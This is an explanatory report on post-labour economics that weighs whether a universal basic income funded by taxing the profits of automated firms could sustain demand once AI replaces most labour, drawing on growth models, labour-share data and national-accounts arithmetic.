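# Post-labour economics: can a universal basic income paid from a profit tax sustain demand once AI replaces nearly all labour?

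## The question and the economic terms it needs

Post-labour economics is the study of how an economy would work if machines did nearly all paid work. Today, wages pay for most of what households buy. Firms pay workers, workers spend the money in shops, and the shops' income helps pay the next round of wages. If firms could produce everything with artificial intelligence (AI) and robots, they would stop paying wages, and most people would lose the income they now use to buy the firms' goods. One proposal is to tax the profits of the automated firms and pay the revenue to everyone as an equal, regular sum. Its supporters expect this to relieve poverty and keep people buying enough to match what the machines can produce.

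### The circular flow of income

Economists call the loop between firms and households the circular flow of income. It rests on the accounting rule that every dollar spent is income for somebody. When a customer pays ten dollars for a meal, part goes to the cook, part to the landlord, part to the farmer and the wholesaler, and the restaurant's owner keeps the rest. Across a whole economy, leaving aside taxes, foreign trade and the wear of equipment, the value of everything produced equals wages plus the income of the people who own firms, land and machines. The fraction paid as wages is called the labour share.

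An economy's total income equals the value of what it produces, and automation does not change this. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If machines take over all the work and output stays the same, wages fall to zero and the owners' income rises to 100. Total income is unchanged and, in principle, still enough to buy everything. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes how households with less income spend less, so businesses lose customers even as their capacity to produce grows. This covers only the workers' side, since the owners now have the 60 that the workers lost.

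An owner can spend profits on consumption, invest them in new machines or save them. Savings return to the flow of spending when somebody else borrows and spends them. If owners want to save more than anyone wants to borrow, some goods go unsold. Firms then cut production, and incomes fall until the excess saving has disappeared. Machines can therefore stand idle even though running them at full capacity would generate enough income to buy all their output.

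The postlabour limit is the scenario in which machines can do nearly all paid work and the labour share falls towards zero. Whether an economy would ever reach it depends largely on how easily machines can replace people in the last remaining tasks, a question for growth theory. Many economists doubt that it would. The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, quoted in a Project Syndicate survey of its commentators, finds few cases in which technical progress in a market economy directly impoverished unskilled workers.

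### Spending, capacity and the sources of income

Aggregate demand is total spending on output: household consumption, business investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Potential output is what the economy could produce if it made full use of its machines and people. Today it depends heavily on the number of workers. If AI replaced nearly all labour, it would depend on machines, energy and materials instead, and could grow much faster. When demand falls short of potential output, firms have unsold stock and idle equipment, and when demand exceeds it, buyers bid up prices. A basic income meant to sustain demand can therefore be too small or too large, and the right size changes as potential output grows.

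How much a payment adds to demand depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends on consumption. If poor households would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and rich households 30 cents, taxing a dollar from a rich household and giving it to a poor one raises consumption by 60 cents. The argument that redistribution raises demand depends on this difference. If both households spent the same share, the transfer would change who consumes and what they buy, but not total consumption. The gain is larger the less the rich household cuts its spending because of the tax, and that cut may be very small. Someone with a billion dollars who pays an extra million in tax may not reduce their spending at all.

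A universal basic income is a regular, equal, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The Basic Income Earth Network specifies that it goes to each individual, with no means test or work requirement. This report calls the payment "the dividend" when it is funded from profits. If AI replaces nearly all labour, the population divides roughly into owners, who live on income from firms and capital, and recipients, who own little or nothing and live on the dividend. Owners also receive the dividend, but they pay more in tax than they get back.

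Profits themselves have two parts, and the distinction matters a great deal for taxation. Take a delivery company that buys robots for 1,000,000 dollars. Its owners could have earned 5 per cent a year on a comparable investment elsewhere, so the robots have to bring in at least 50,000 dollars a year, after wear and running costs, to justify the purchase. That 50,000 is the normal return: the return just sufficient to make an investment worth undertaking. Now suppose that the company also holds a patent on its routing system, which keeps rivals out, and that it earns 130,000. The other 80,000 is economic rent, meaning profit above the normal return. (The word has a wider sense here than in housing, although scarce land is one source of such rent.)

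Economic rent is income beyond the wages needed to get people to work and the normal return needed to get them to invest in machines. The owners would have bought the robots for a return of 50,000 a year, so a government could tax much of the 80,000 without stopping the purchase. A tax that cut into the 50,000 would make some robots not worth buying and leave less output to share. Nobody knows how much of an automated economy's profit would be rent. If many firms owned equally good robots, competition would push prices down towards cost, so buyers would gain from cheaper goods and there would be little rent to tax.

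### Three questions that the debate runs together

Whether all output is sold depends on total spending, not on the number of buyers. Owners could order enough yachts, and firms enough data centres from one another, to keep the machines running at full capacity while most people had nothing.

Whether people are fed is a question about distribution. A modest dividend might secure food and housing for everyone even if half the factories stood idle for lack of orders. There is a fair amount of evidence that cash payments reduce hardship, but that alone does not show that they would keep an automated economy at capacity. An economy at full capacity could also leave some people without enough to eat.

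Paying Americans 10,000 dollars a year would cost about 3 trillion dollars annually, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. Whether a government can collect the tax to fund this depends on the law and on how firms respond, since companies can move profits to countries that tax them less. The Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with sharing the gains from AI, wants a progressive tax on corporate profits worldwide, and its *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* notes that this would need global coordination. A tax on AI alone has a different weakness. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that a tax heavy enough to slow the adoption of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious money will probably do little to slow adoption. A single AI tax therefore involves a trade-off between protecting jobs and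 paying for a dividend.

### Where the idea comes from

Worry about machinery is about as old as the factory. The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would benefit workers by making goods cheaper, without reducing demand for their labour. He withdrew that opinion in a chapter added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He explained that he had wrongly assumed that whenever a society's net income (roughly, profits and rents) increased, its gross income, which also includes wages, would increase too. An employer can gain from a machine that raises net income while gross income shrinks, and Ricardo now thought that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers. Ricardo was concerned with wages, but the Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi also worried about sales. According to Luxemburg, the Marxist theorist who retold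 the dispute in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Sismondi's criticism grew out of England's first commercial crisis. A disciple of Ricardo held that production and demand are two sides of one exchange. Sismondi replied with the example of the Leipzig book fair, where booksellers can swap their whole stocks with one another without anyone buying a book to read. Effective demand, he wrote, comes only from people who want the books and will make sacrifices to get them. In a passage that appears in *Functional socialism*, he blamed the calamity on "the unjust distribution of the goods produced", not on the machines.

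Later writers focused on who owns the machines and who buys what they make. The British economist James Meade, in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), imagined automation that left a few people with immensely profitable industries and pushed many of the rest into domestic service for them. He wanted property spread much more widely, and over several decades he also argued for a "social dividend", an equal payment to every citizen. Martin Ford, a futurist and the author of *Rise of the Robots*, argued that workers are also customers. It does not matter if machines make everything, he told Quartz, "but people have to have money to buy it." The universal basic dividend proposed by Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, addresses both ownership and demand. As Project Syndicate summarises it, the returns on all capital would finance the payment,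 and society would become a shareholder in every corporation. The public would then hold a property right like any other shareholder's, whereas a profit tax gives it a claim that each new parliament can alter.

### Who proposes it now

Among the heads of the large AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come closest to proposing a profit-funded basic income. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests paying for one with "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. Before that point he would rather use wage insurance, which makes up part of the lost pay when somebody has to take a worse-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He accepts that these measures would reduce efficiency somewhat and expects growth from AI to make up for it. Both are labour-based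 transfers, meaning support that people receive through or because of work, so they stop being useful once there is hardly any work.

Amodei's two sources of money are a profit tax and a capital gains tax. A profit tax takes a share of what a firm has left after its costs, before the owners receive anything. A capital gains tax is paid by the owners, usually when they sell an asset that has risen in value, so a shareholder who doesn't sell may pay nothing for decades. Amodei doesn't specify which companies are "relevant". If he means only those that develop AI, the profit tax would not cover banks, retailers and haulage firms that use AI to replace their staff.

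Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, is more specific about what to tax. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him suggesting a basic income funded by high taxes on the profits of America's biggest corporations. Reich offers this as one of several options, alongside wealth taxes to fund childcare and healthcare. He also makes Ford's argument that the leaders of AI companies will need a public with enough money to buy what AI delivers.

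Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers shared ownership to a basic income. In April 2026 he said he no longer believed in a basic income as much as he once had, according to City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. That month OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper it described as early and exploratory. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes the paper's passage on raising more tax from capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns". The paper's larger proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay out its returns directly. This is a form of universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the ownership of firms instead of a tax-funded payment.

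The paper does not settle how the fund would get its assets. In an earlier proposal by Altman, described in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept every share, and each new issue diluted all holders alike, it would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of such a company after n years, or about 22 per cent after ten years and half after roughly 27. More recent plans name a fixed stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a transfer of 5 per cent of the leading AI companies' equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 per cent, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). The effect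 on demand would depend on payouts as well as the size of the stake. Shares provide money to spend only when companies pay dividends or the fund sells, and a fast-growing company that reinvests all its profits may pay no dividends for years.

Elon Musk makes the largest promise and gives the least detail about how to finance it. In an April 2026 post quoted in The Washington Times (2026), he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He did not name a tax. He argued that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", which suggests that he has newly created money in mind. He expects potential output to grow so quickly that demand cannot catch up. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long written in favour of basic income, called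 this possible but naïve in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. Musk's argument also leaves out goods that robots cannot multiply, such as city-centre land, whose price could rise even while manufactured goods became very cheap. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, denies that AI will leave people jobless and predicts that large payments for not working would do so instead.

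The anthropologist Jason Hickel accepts the prospect of mass unemployment but rejects a basic income. Hickel (2026) argues that AI is the product of all published human creation, so nobody has a good claim to own it privately. He says a basic income would leave AI in private hands and its owners in charge of the surplus, just as workers lose what leverage they have. He considers the reply that a basic income is how people would collect their share of a common product, and asks what would enforce their right to that share if they owned nothing. He also points out that Thomas Paine, an early advocate of such payments, recommended them so as not to "derange any present possessors" of land. Hickel proposes collective ownership under democratic management instead.

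This argument about power doesn't address whether a dividend would keep the machines in use, but it does bear on whether the dividend would last, since recipients with no work to withhold could defend it only with their votes. Public ownership has some of the same weakness because a legislature could sell the public stake, though a sale is slower and more visible than a cut in a tax rate.

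## Growth theory: how the labour share could fall to almost nothing

Growth theory explains how output depends on machines, workers and technology, and how the resulting income is divided between owners and workers. In its standard models, the labour share falls towards zero only if machines can do every kind of work essential to production and come to far outnumber people. If people remain essential for even a few tasks, automation can leave the labour share unchanged or raise it.

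### People, AI and physical capital

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, derive these conditions from a small model. Output, Y, needs physical capital, K, and cognitive input, S. Physical capital covers buildings, ordinary machines, robots and the computer hardware that AI runs on, known as compute. Cognitive input is the thinking that directs the machines. It can come from people, H, or from AI software, AI:

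Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), where θ is negative

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. A negative θ makes physical capital and cognitive input complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with cranes and crane drivers. The substitution parameter ω measures how easily AI can replace people. If ω is negative, people and AI are complements. If it lies between 0 and 1, AI can do the work without people, and at exactly 1 each unit of AI replaces the same amount of human work, however much AI is already in use.

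If people and AI each earn roughly what they contribute to output, the model fixes how they split the income from cognitive work:

people's income ÷ AI's income = β/(1 − β) × (H/AI)^ω

The supply of AI grows much faster than the supply of human thought, so H/AI shrinks towards zero. If H/AI is raised to a positive power, the result also shrinks to zero, and AI takes nearly all the income. If the power is negative, the result grows without limit, and people take nearly all the income. Suppose people and AI start with equal quantities and equal incomes, and AI then grows a hundredfold while human work stays the same.

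| ω | People's part of the income from cognitive work | People's total pay compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99% | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 1% | unchanged |

The last column assumes that physical capital grows in step with cognitive input, so the price of cognitive work stays the same. Pay rises most in the middle row, even though people's share of income falls from half to an eleventh.

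### Three cases

In the first case, AI remains a tool and ω is negative. Design software is a rough example, since an architect can use a lot of it but somebody still has to decide what to build. As AI becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks to nothing. Physical capital keeps a steady share, because people keep investing until it has grown in line with cognitive input. If that share were 40 per cent, workers would receive the other 60 per cent.

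In the second case, AI takes over some essential tasks completely but cannot do others. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in which some goods become cheap to make and a growing share of spending goes to those whose productivity has not risen. AI's share of income may rise for a long time, but Growiec and colleagues find that it eventually falls back to zero and the labour share ends up where it would have been in the first case.

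In the third, AI can do every essential task, and ω is positive throughout. People's share of the income from cognitive work falls to zero, and so does the labour share. In the model, the owners of AI software then collect all the income, but only for a while. Software can spread to all the available hardware, so cognitive input becomes abundant and physical capital becomes scarce. Because the two are complements, income shifts to physical capital. In the limit, the owners of compute, robots and other physical capital receive all of it, and the software's share also falls to zero.

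That last result is less secure, because Growiec and colleagues leave the structure of markets open. A company with the only copy of the best model could charge for it however little it cost to run. A monopolist's extra income would be economic rent, whereas much of the income from hardware would be the normal return, so the split between them affects how much a profit tax could safely take. The labour share falls to zero either way. They also assume that savings turn into new machines, so their results cover who earns the income but not whether anybody spends it.

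The third case would break with history. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital and labour have so far been complements. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 per cent, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, in the United States at least, capital does not easily replace labour. Robots that could do everything a worker does would stop the return on capital from falling, because each new robot would be a worker as well as a tool. As robots multiplied, their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

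### A small share can still be a decent wage

Suppose that output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60. The labour share falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, although at unchanged prices workers can buy as much as before. The owners' income rises from 40 to 940. These workers would have no greater need of a dividend to prevent hardship than before. But wages would pay for only 6 per cent of what the economy can produce, and spending from other income would have to cover the rest.

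Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that the labour share would fall to almost nothing in an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all valuable work given enough compute. No employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job. That cost stays above zero because compute always has other uses. As compute expands, output grows with it, but wages stay under this ceiling, so their share of output becomes negligible.

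Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI arrived. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages, so in a competitive market employers outside the zone must offer at least as much. The argument applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose badly. It also requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both.

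Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, are less confident. They distinguish between machines that can replace all human work, but may be too expensive to use, and machines that make labour economically redundant. Labour is redundant in the strong sense when machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. The second kind of machine could follow the first fairly quickly. If a machine that replaces a worker in the hardest job costs 1 billion dollars, subsistence costs 1,000 dollars, and machine costs halve every two years, the machine's cost would fall to subsistence level after about 20 halvings, or 40 years.

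Labour could also become redundant even while production still needed people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to press the machines' on-switch each morning. Production would stop without that worker, but a second worker would add almost nothing, and with many applicants for the job the wage could fall below subsistence. They accept that there is no fixed amount of work and that new jobs can always appear, but they worry that the new jobs would not pay enough to live on.

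Comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive country still gains by trading with a more productive one, does not settle the matter either. It implies that people would still have useful work to do, but trade theory assumes that each country's workers exist whether or not their earnings cover their upkeep. The difference between Restrepo's view and that of Korinek and Juelfs therefore depends largely on food, land and energy. If machines use these so much more productively than people that their owners bid up the price of necessities relative to wages, a worker whose wage buys as many manufactured goods as before could still go hungry.

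Two other models cover outcomes between rising and collapsing wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, a measure of how readily one replaces the other, exceeds one. It lowers the wage only above a higher threshold, and between the two thresholds the wage rises while the labour share falls. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens as the set of tasks that need people shrinks to nothing. Whether labour income survives depends mainly on whether AI raises people's productivity in the remaining tasks fast enough to make up for the tasks they lose.

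### Bottlenecks

The main argument against the limit is that some tasks will always need people, and that a few such tasks are enough. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call them weak links, since output can be no greater than the scarcest essential task allows. Their examples include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night. They calculate what would happen if machines did a third of the economy's work, roughly all cognitive labour, with infinite productivity. The gain in output is

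(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the automated part of the economy and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, which they consider realistic, output rises by less than a fifth. The other two-thirds of the work holds everything back.

In their long-run simulations, capital's share of income reaches 100 per cent if machines eventually do every task. If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, capital's share falls to zero and all income goes to workers, because output from the automated tasks becomes almost free. Workers do better here than in the second case of Growiec and colleagues, where people always need physical capital to work with and its owners keep a share. In an intermediate case, the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and capital's share settles at about 36 per cent, close to its present level.

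So even if AI replaced nearly all labour, in the sense of doing 99 per cent of the tasks, the economy need not be close to the postlabour limit. The labour share could be 64 per cent, with everybody working in the remaining 1 per cent of tasks for high wages. There would then be less profit to fund a dividend and a smaller shortfall in demand for it to make up. If machines go on improving as they have across American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti find that the three paths of growth are almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one the economy was on. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, the fully automated path would diverge much sooner, and growth would become explosive before 2060. These dates are rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken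 over in each period, a measurement they call heroic.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is a strong argument about timing, but a weaker argument that the limit will never arrive, because AI may learn tasks like choosing the matrix.

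Physical work may take longer to automate. According to Moravec's paradox, abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the movement and perception that come naturally to a small child. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's framework. It finds that if total compute has an upper limit, human labour can last if automating a physical task takes a very large amount of compute. If compute grows without limit, human labour lasts only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of compute. That is much harder to believe, since human bodies already show that matter can be arranged to do the work. Restrepo himself concludes that AI would eventually take over every essential task, leaving people some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality and live performance.

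### Services that people want from people

Customers' preference for human workers could be a different kind of bottleneck. People may go to a concert or a football match partly because human beings are playing. Korinek and Juelfs call such work nostalgic jobs, and list three conditions for it to keep wages up. Customers must be able to tell people from machines. They must still prefer people when the machine is as good or better, which is harder to imagine for a judge or a surgeon than for a singer. They must also have enough income to pay. A dividend could help meet this last condition and be partly self-reinforcing, since recipients who spent it on one another's services would create wages. Owners who also preferred human workers could create wages in the same way.

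Even a mild preference for human services could have a large effect. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows this with a simple measure of consumer satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services, such as other people's company and talent. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, so these consumers could live well without any human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, and prices depend on the value of the extra unit. As machine-made goods become more plentiful, consumers therefore spend a larger share of their money on human services. With L fixed at 1, that share is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

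Trammell nevertheless thinks that this will slow the fall in the labour share without preventing it. Human services would have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as beautiful beaches, minerals and patented products, and with armies and advertising, whose value depends on having more than a rival. People's time is also scarce, and an evening spent watching a human actor could be spent on far more absorbing entertainment.

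His best argument concerns new products. The formula treats machine-made goods as a single product that people tire of, but firms keep inventing new ones. Herders in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have expected people to have enough horses, cheese and yurts eventually and to spend the rest of their income on singers. Today people spend their money on cars and phones. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of American output, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6 per cent. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, largely because competitors developed many alternatives.

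The analogies are suggestive, but people may be loyal to other humans in a way that soda drinkers are not loyal to a recipe. Trammell grants that audiences might never prefer watching machines play football. Even then, a few star performers could receive most of the income from such work, which would keep the labour share above zero without giving most people a wage.

### How far away the limit is

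The American labour share is low for the modern era but far from zero. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in production, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports the same fall as a share of gross domestic product, which should in principle equal gross domestic income, though statisticians estimate the two from different data.

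The official labour share, which uses a different measure, is higher, at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The decline therefore started two decades before today's AI systems existed, so AI cannot have caused most of it.

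The decline has also been slow. In US businesses outside farming, the labour share fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent at the start of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). At that average pace, it would take nearly three more centuries to reach zero. Reaching the postlabour limit would require AI to do something quite different from what has happened so far.

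Evidence that AI has begun to lower the labour share is mixed. Growiec and colleagues cite research finding that AI development lowers it across European regions, but also studies finding disappointing economic effects outside a few uses, such as coding and telemarketing. They suspect that adoption is delayed because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding that past automation caused most of the fall in real wages among less-educated American workers in recent decades. They also report that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. New work has replaced old work before, but only because there were always tasks that machines could not do.

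In Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed human brains' share of the economy's total computing power. He puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. To lower the ceiling on the labour share to 1 per cent, total compute would have to grow between 8 million and 800 million times. That would take 23 to 30 years if it doubled every year, and the ceiling would matter only once AI could do all the work. More efficient software would shorten this time, because a machine might then need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

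Forecasts of when machines could replace all human labour vary by more than 70 years. Trammell cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date soon after 2100 for the full automation of labour, but they answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress. An earlier survey, reported by Korinek and Juelfs, put the chance of humans becoming technologically redundant by the early 2060s at 50%, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence in 2029. All these dates are for what machines will be able to do, and firms would still need time to build enough of them.

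## National accounts: the arithmetic of paying customers out of profits

If AI did all the work, nobody would earn a wage and all income in the national accounts would be profit. The blogger daveshap, in *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, divides household income into wages, returns on capital and government transfers, and argues that without wages the other two would have to sustain demand. But firms also buy machines from one another, and a small model can track both household and firm spending.

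### An economy without wages

Take an economy with no foreign trade and no government purchases. Potential output is Y, and when the machines run at full capacity, income is also Y, all of it profit. The government taxes a share t of the profit and pays it out as equal dividends. Recipients spend a fraction a of the dividend, owners spend a fraction b of what the tax leaves them, and firms spend a share i of output on new machines and buildings. (Owners get the dividend too, but the model assumes that they are too few for this to matter.) All output finds a buyer when

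atY + b(1 − t)Y + iY = Y

Dividing by Y and solving for t gives

t = (1 − b − i)/(a − b)

The numerator is the share of output that would go unsold at full capacity without a dividend. The denominator is the extra spending from each dollar the tax moves from an owner to a recipient.

Suppose that recipients spend 90 per cent of the dividend and owners spend 20 per cent of what they keep. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas uses these values for workers and owners in a numerical example. With potential output at 100, the necessary tax depends on investment as follows.

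| Investment | Tax and dividend | Recipients' purchases | Owners' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 77 | 3 |
| 50 | 43 | 39 | 11 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Rich countries invest roughly a fifth of their output today. If that continued, the government would have to tax about 86 per cent of all profit to fund a dividend large enough for people to buy what the machines could produce. If investment rose to half of output, the tax rate would fall to 43 per cent. At 80 per cent, no dividend would be needed to sustain demand, because most output would be new machines and owners would buy the rest.

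Demand therefore requires a dividend only to the extent that owners neither spend nor invest their profits. Imas similarly told Patel in an interview that AI would shrink the economy only if owners wanted nothing more to buy and did not invest their money either. Patel found it hard to believe that people who owned such powerful AI would stop building data centres to run it. Judging whether investment could absorb so much saving requires models of spending.

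Buying existing shares is different from this kind of investment. *Squaring the Circular Flow*, by Tree of Woe, describes three firms that pay 7,000 dollars in wages and sell consumer goods worth 10,000. The example illustrates the economist George Reisman's argument that owners buy the remaining 3,000 dollars' worth out of their profits, so the circular flow could in principle continue without any wages. Tree of Woe replies that a hedge fund manager might consume only 10 cents of each dollar and put the other 90 into more capital, which would leave goods unsold. That is true if the 90 cents sits in a bank and nobody borrows it. If the manager orders new machines, the money goes straight to the firms that make them. If the manager buys existing shares, it goes to the seller, and the effect on demand depends on what the seller does with it.

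### Demand and support need different dividends

People could live on a much smaller dividend than the one needed to sustain demand. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* estimates that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 per cent of gross domestic product, down from over 9 per cent half a century ago. That figure applies to a country where most people earn wages. Without wages, the cost would be closer to the total paid out to everyone, and 10,000 dollars a year for each American is roughly a tenth of current output.

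A dividend of a tenth would fall far short of filling the gap in the first two rows of the table, but in the last row it would be too much. Recipients would spend 9 and owners would spend 2 less, bringing total spending to 107 when the economy can produce only 100. For recipients to consume more, owners would have to consume less or firms would have to invest less, which a central bank could bring about by raising interest rates. The dividend would still be worth paying as support for people without income, but it would not increase output.

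### What the formula holds fixed

The formula assumes that owners and recipients each spend a fixed share of their income. If owners spent half of what they kept, instead of a fifth, the tax rate in the first row would fall from 86 to 75 per cent. If recipients saved a tenth of the dividend and investment were below a tenth of output, no tax rate would be high enough, because even if the government paid out all profit, recipients would save more than was invested.

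It also leaves out spending that does not depend on current income, such as purchases from past savings. Imas includes some of this, together with a small remaining wage share, and calculates that investment would have to exceed 50 per cent of output to keep production at its pre-AI level, compared with 80 per cent in the no-wage model without a dividend. But spending that does not depend on current income would matter less as the economy grew. If people spent 20 from past savings, the tax rate in the first row would be 57 per cent when potential output was 100 and 83 per cent when it was 1,000.

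Because the formula gives a share of output, the dividend has to grow with the economy. A payment fixed at 86 would equal only 43 per cent of output once output doubled. Growiec and colleagues suggest indexing a basic income to total output, disposable income or the stock of capital. A profit tax with a constant rate does this without an indexing rule, as long as the government pays out whatever it collects.

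The most doubtful assumption is that investment stays the same when the tax rises. Suppose that each percentage point on the tax rate lowers investment by k percentage points of output, and let i be what investment would be without the tax. The formula becomes

t = (1 − b − i)/(a − b − k)

If investment starts at half of output and k is 0.2, the necessary tax rate is 60 per cent instead of 43. If investment starts at a fifth of output, a k of 0.1 pushes the rate to 100 per cent, and at any higher k no rate is enough. Once k reaches a − b, which is 0.7 here, the tax removes at least as much investment as the dividend adds in consumption, so a larger dividend no longer raises demand. A tax that fell only on economic rent would keep k close to zero.

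### Paying one's own customers

A common objection is that the firms would just be handing customers the money to buy the firms' own goods. Some people see this as the attraction, and a 2018 commentary in UnHerd attributed Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for basic income to worry about its customers' spending power. Others find it absurd. In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 3*, Exley imagines a Netflix subscription that sells for 15 dollars but costs only pennies to supply. The government gives the customer 15 dollars, the customer pays Netflix, and Netflix returns nearly all of it in tax.

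The objection is right for a single firm. Suppose a firm makes 1 per cent of all sales and gives away a million dollars. If recipients spend 900,000 dollars, about 9,000 returns to that firm and the other 891,000 goes to firms that contributed nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a game-theoretic model of competing firms that automate, also concludes that voluntary profit-sharing does not arise. A tax avoids this problem by making every firm pay at once.

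When all firms pay, they get the money back as a group but give up the goods that recipients buy. A baker who gives a customer ten dollars and then sells him a ten-dollar loaf has the same cash as before and one loaf fewer. Owners are in the same position when the economy is at full capacity. In the second row of the table, recipients receive 39 units of goods that could otherwise have gone to owners as consumption or extra machines.

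Idle capacity changes this, because the baker would not have baked the loaf without the customer's ten dollars. In 1908 Jerome Levy, an American wholesaler of knit goods, started thinking about where profits come from. He would spend 1,000 dollars on rent, merchandise and wages, expecting to get 1,100 back, and he couldn't see where the other 100 came from. According to S Jay Levy's *Profits* (2000), he and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, working about 30 years apart, reached essentially the same answer. If workers spend all their wages, the wages come back to firms as sales, so total profits equal investment plus what owners consume.

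Kalecki added taxes in a 1937 paper, reprinted in Kalecki (1990). He assumed that the government taxes owners' income and pays the revenue to people without work, who spend all of it. Gross profits, P, are then

P = C + I + T

where C is owners' consumption, I is investment and T is the tax. In the short run owners do not change C or I, since investment follows from decisions made earlier and rich people do not cut their standard of living until their income actually falls. So when the government raises the tax by a million dollars, sales and gross profits also rise by a million. Owners pay the million in tax and have exactly what they had before.

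This requires idle machines and, in Kalecki's economy, idle workers. It also requires recipients to save nothing. If they saved a tenth of the payment, owners as a group would be 10 cents worse off for each dollar of tax.

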